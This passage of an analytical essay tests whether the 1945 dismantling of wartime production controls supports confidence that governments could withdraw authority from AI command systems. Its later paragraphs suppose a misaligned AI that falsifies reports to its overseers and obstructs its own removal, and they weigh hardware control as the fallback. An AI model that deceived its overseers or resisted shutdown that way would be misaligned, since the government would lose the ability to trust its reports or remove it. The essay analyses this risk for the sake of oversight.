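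An army that mistakenly disconnects its air defenses may also lose a city, which is a much greater harm than the sales a company loses by pausing a system unnecessarily. Commanders would therefore be more willing to accept an innocent explanation for odd behavior, at least while an enemy could still attack. After a victory as complete as that of 1945, they could be more suspicious. The pauses of 2026 show that operators can stop a system they distrust, but are weak evidence that a military would choose to.

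### Which premise fails

Misalignment does not affect the premises that the wartime expansion was large and that governments quickly reversed it, because both are about the 1940s. The claim that identifiable conditions allowed the reversal also still holds, but the usual list omits the condition that the War Production Board could resist its own closure only through people whom the government could overrule. The same was true of the British and Japanese controls, so comparing the cases could not have revealed this condition.

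The fourth premise, that the conditions would also hold for AI command systems, fails if a system is misaligned and capable enough to distort information about itself or obstruct its removal. The argument still fails if the list of conditions omits the requirement that the system do neither, because the remaining conditions are not enough to ensure withdrawal. The war might be over, the system's legal authority about to expire and a trained staff ready to take over, and the minister might still renew that authority because of reports the system had falsified.

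A misaligned system too weak to resist withdrawal in these ways would not weaken the argument. Current systems may well be that weak, since most of the models that Biyani and colleagues tested nearly always stopped when they could verify the request. A government could still take authority back from a stronger system by cutting off its power and network access. But the government would have to base its confidence in this method on its control of the hardware and on independent information rather than on the 1945 precedent, because nothing that governments dismantled then could have resisted in this way.
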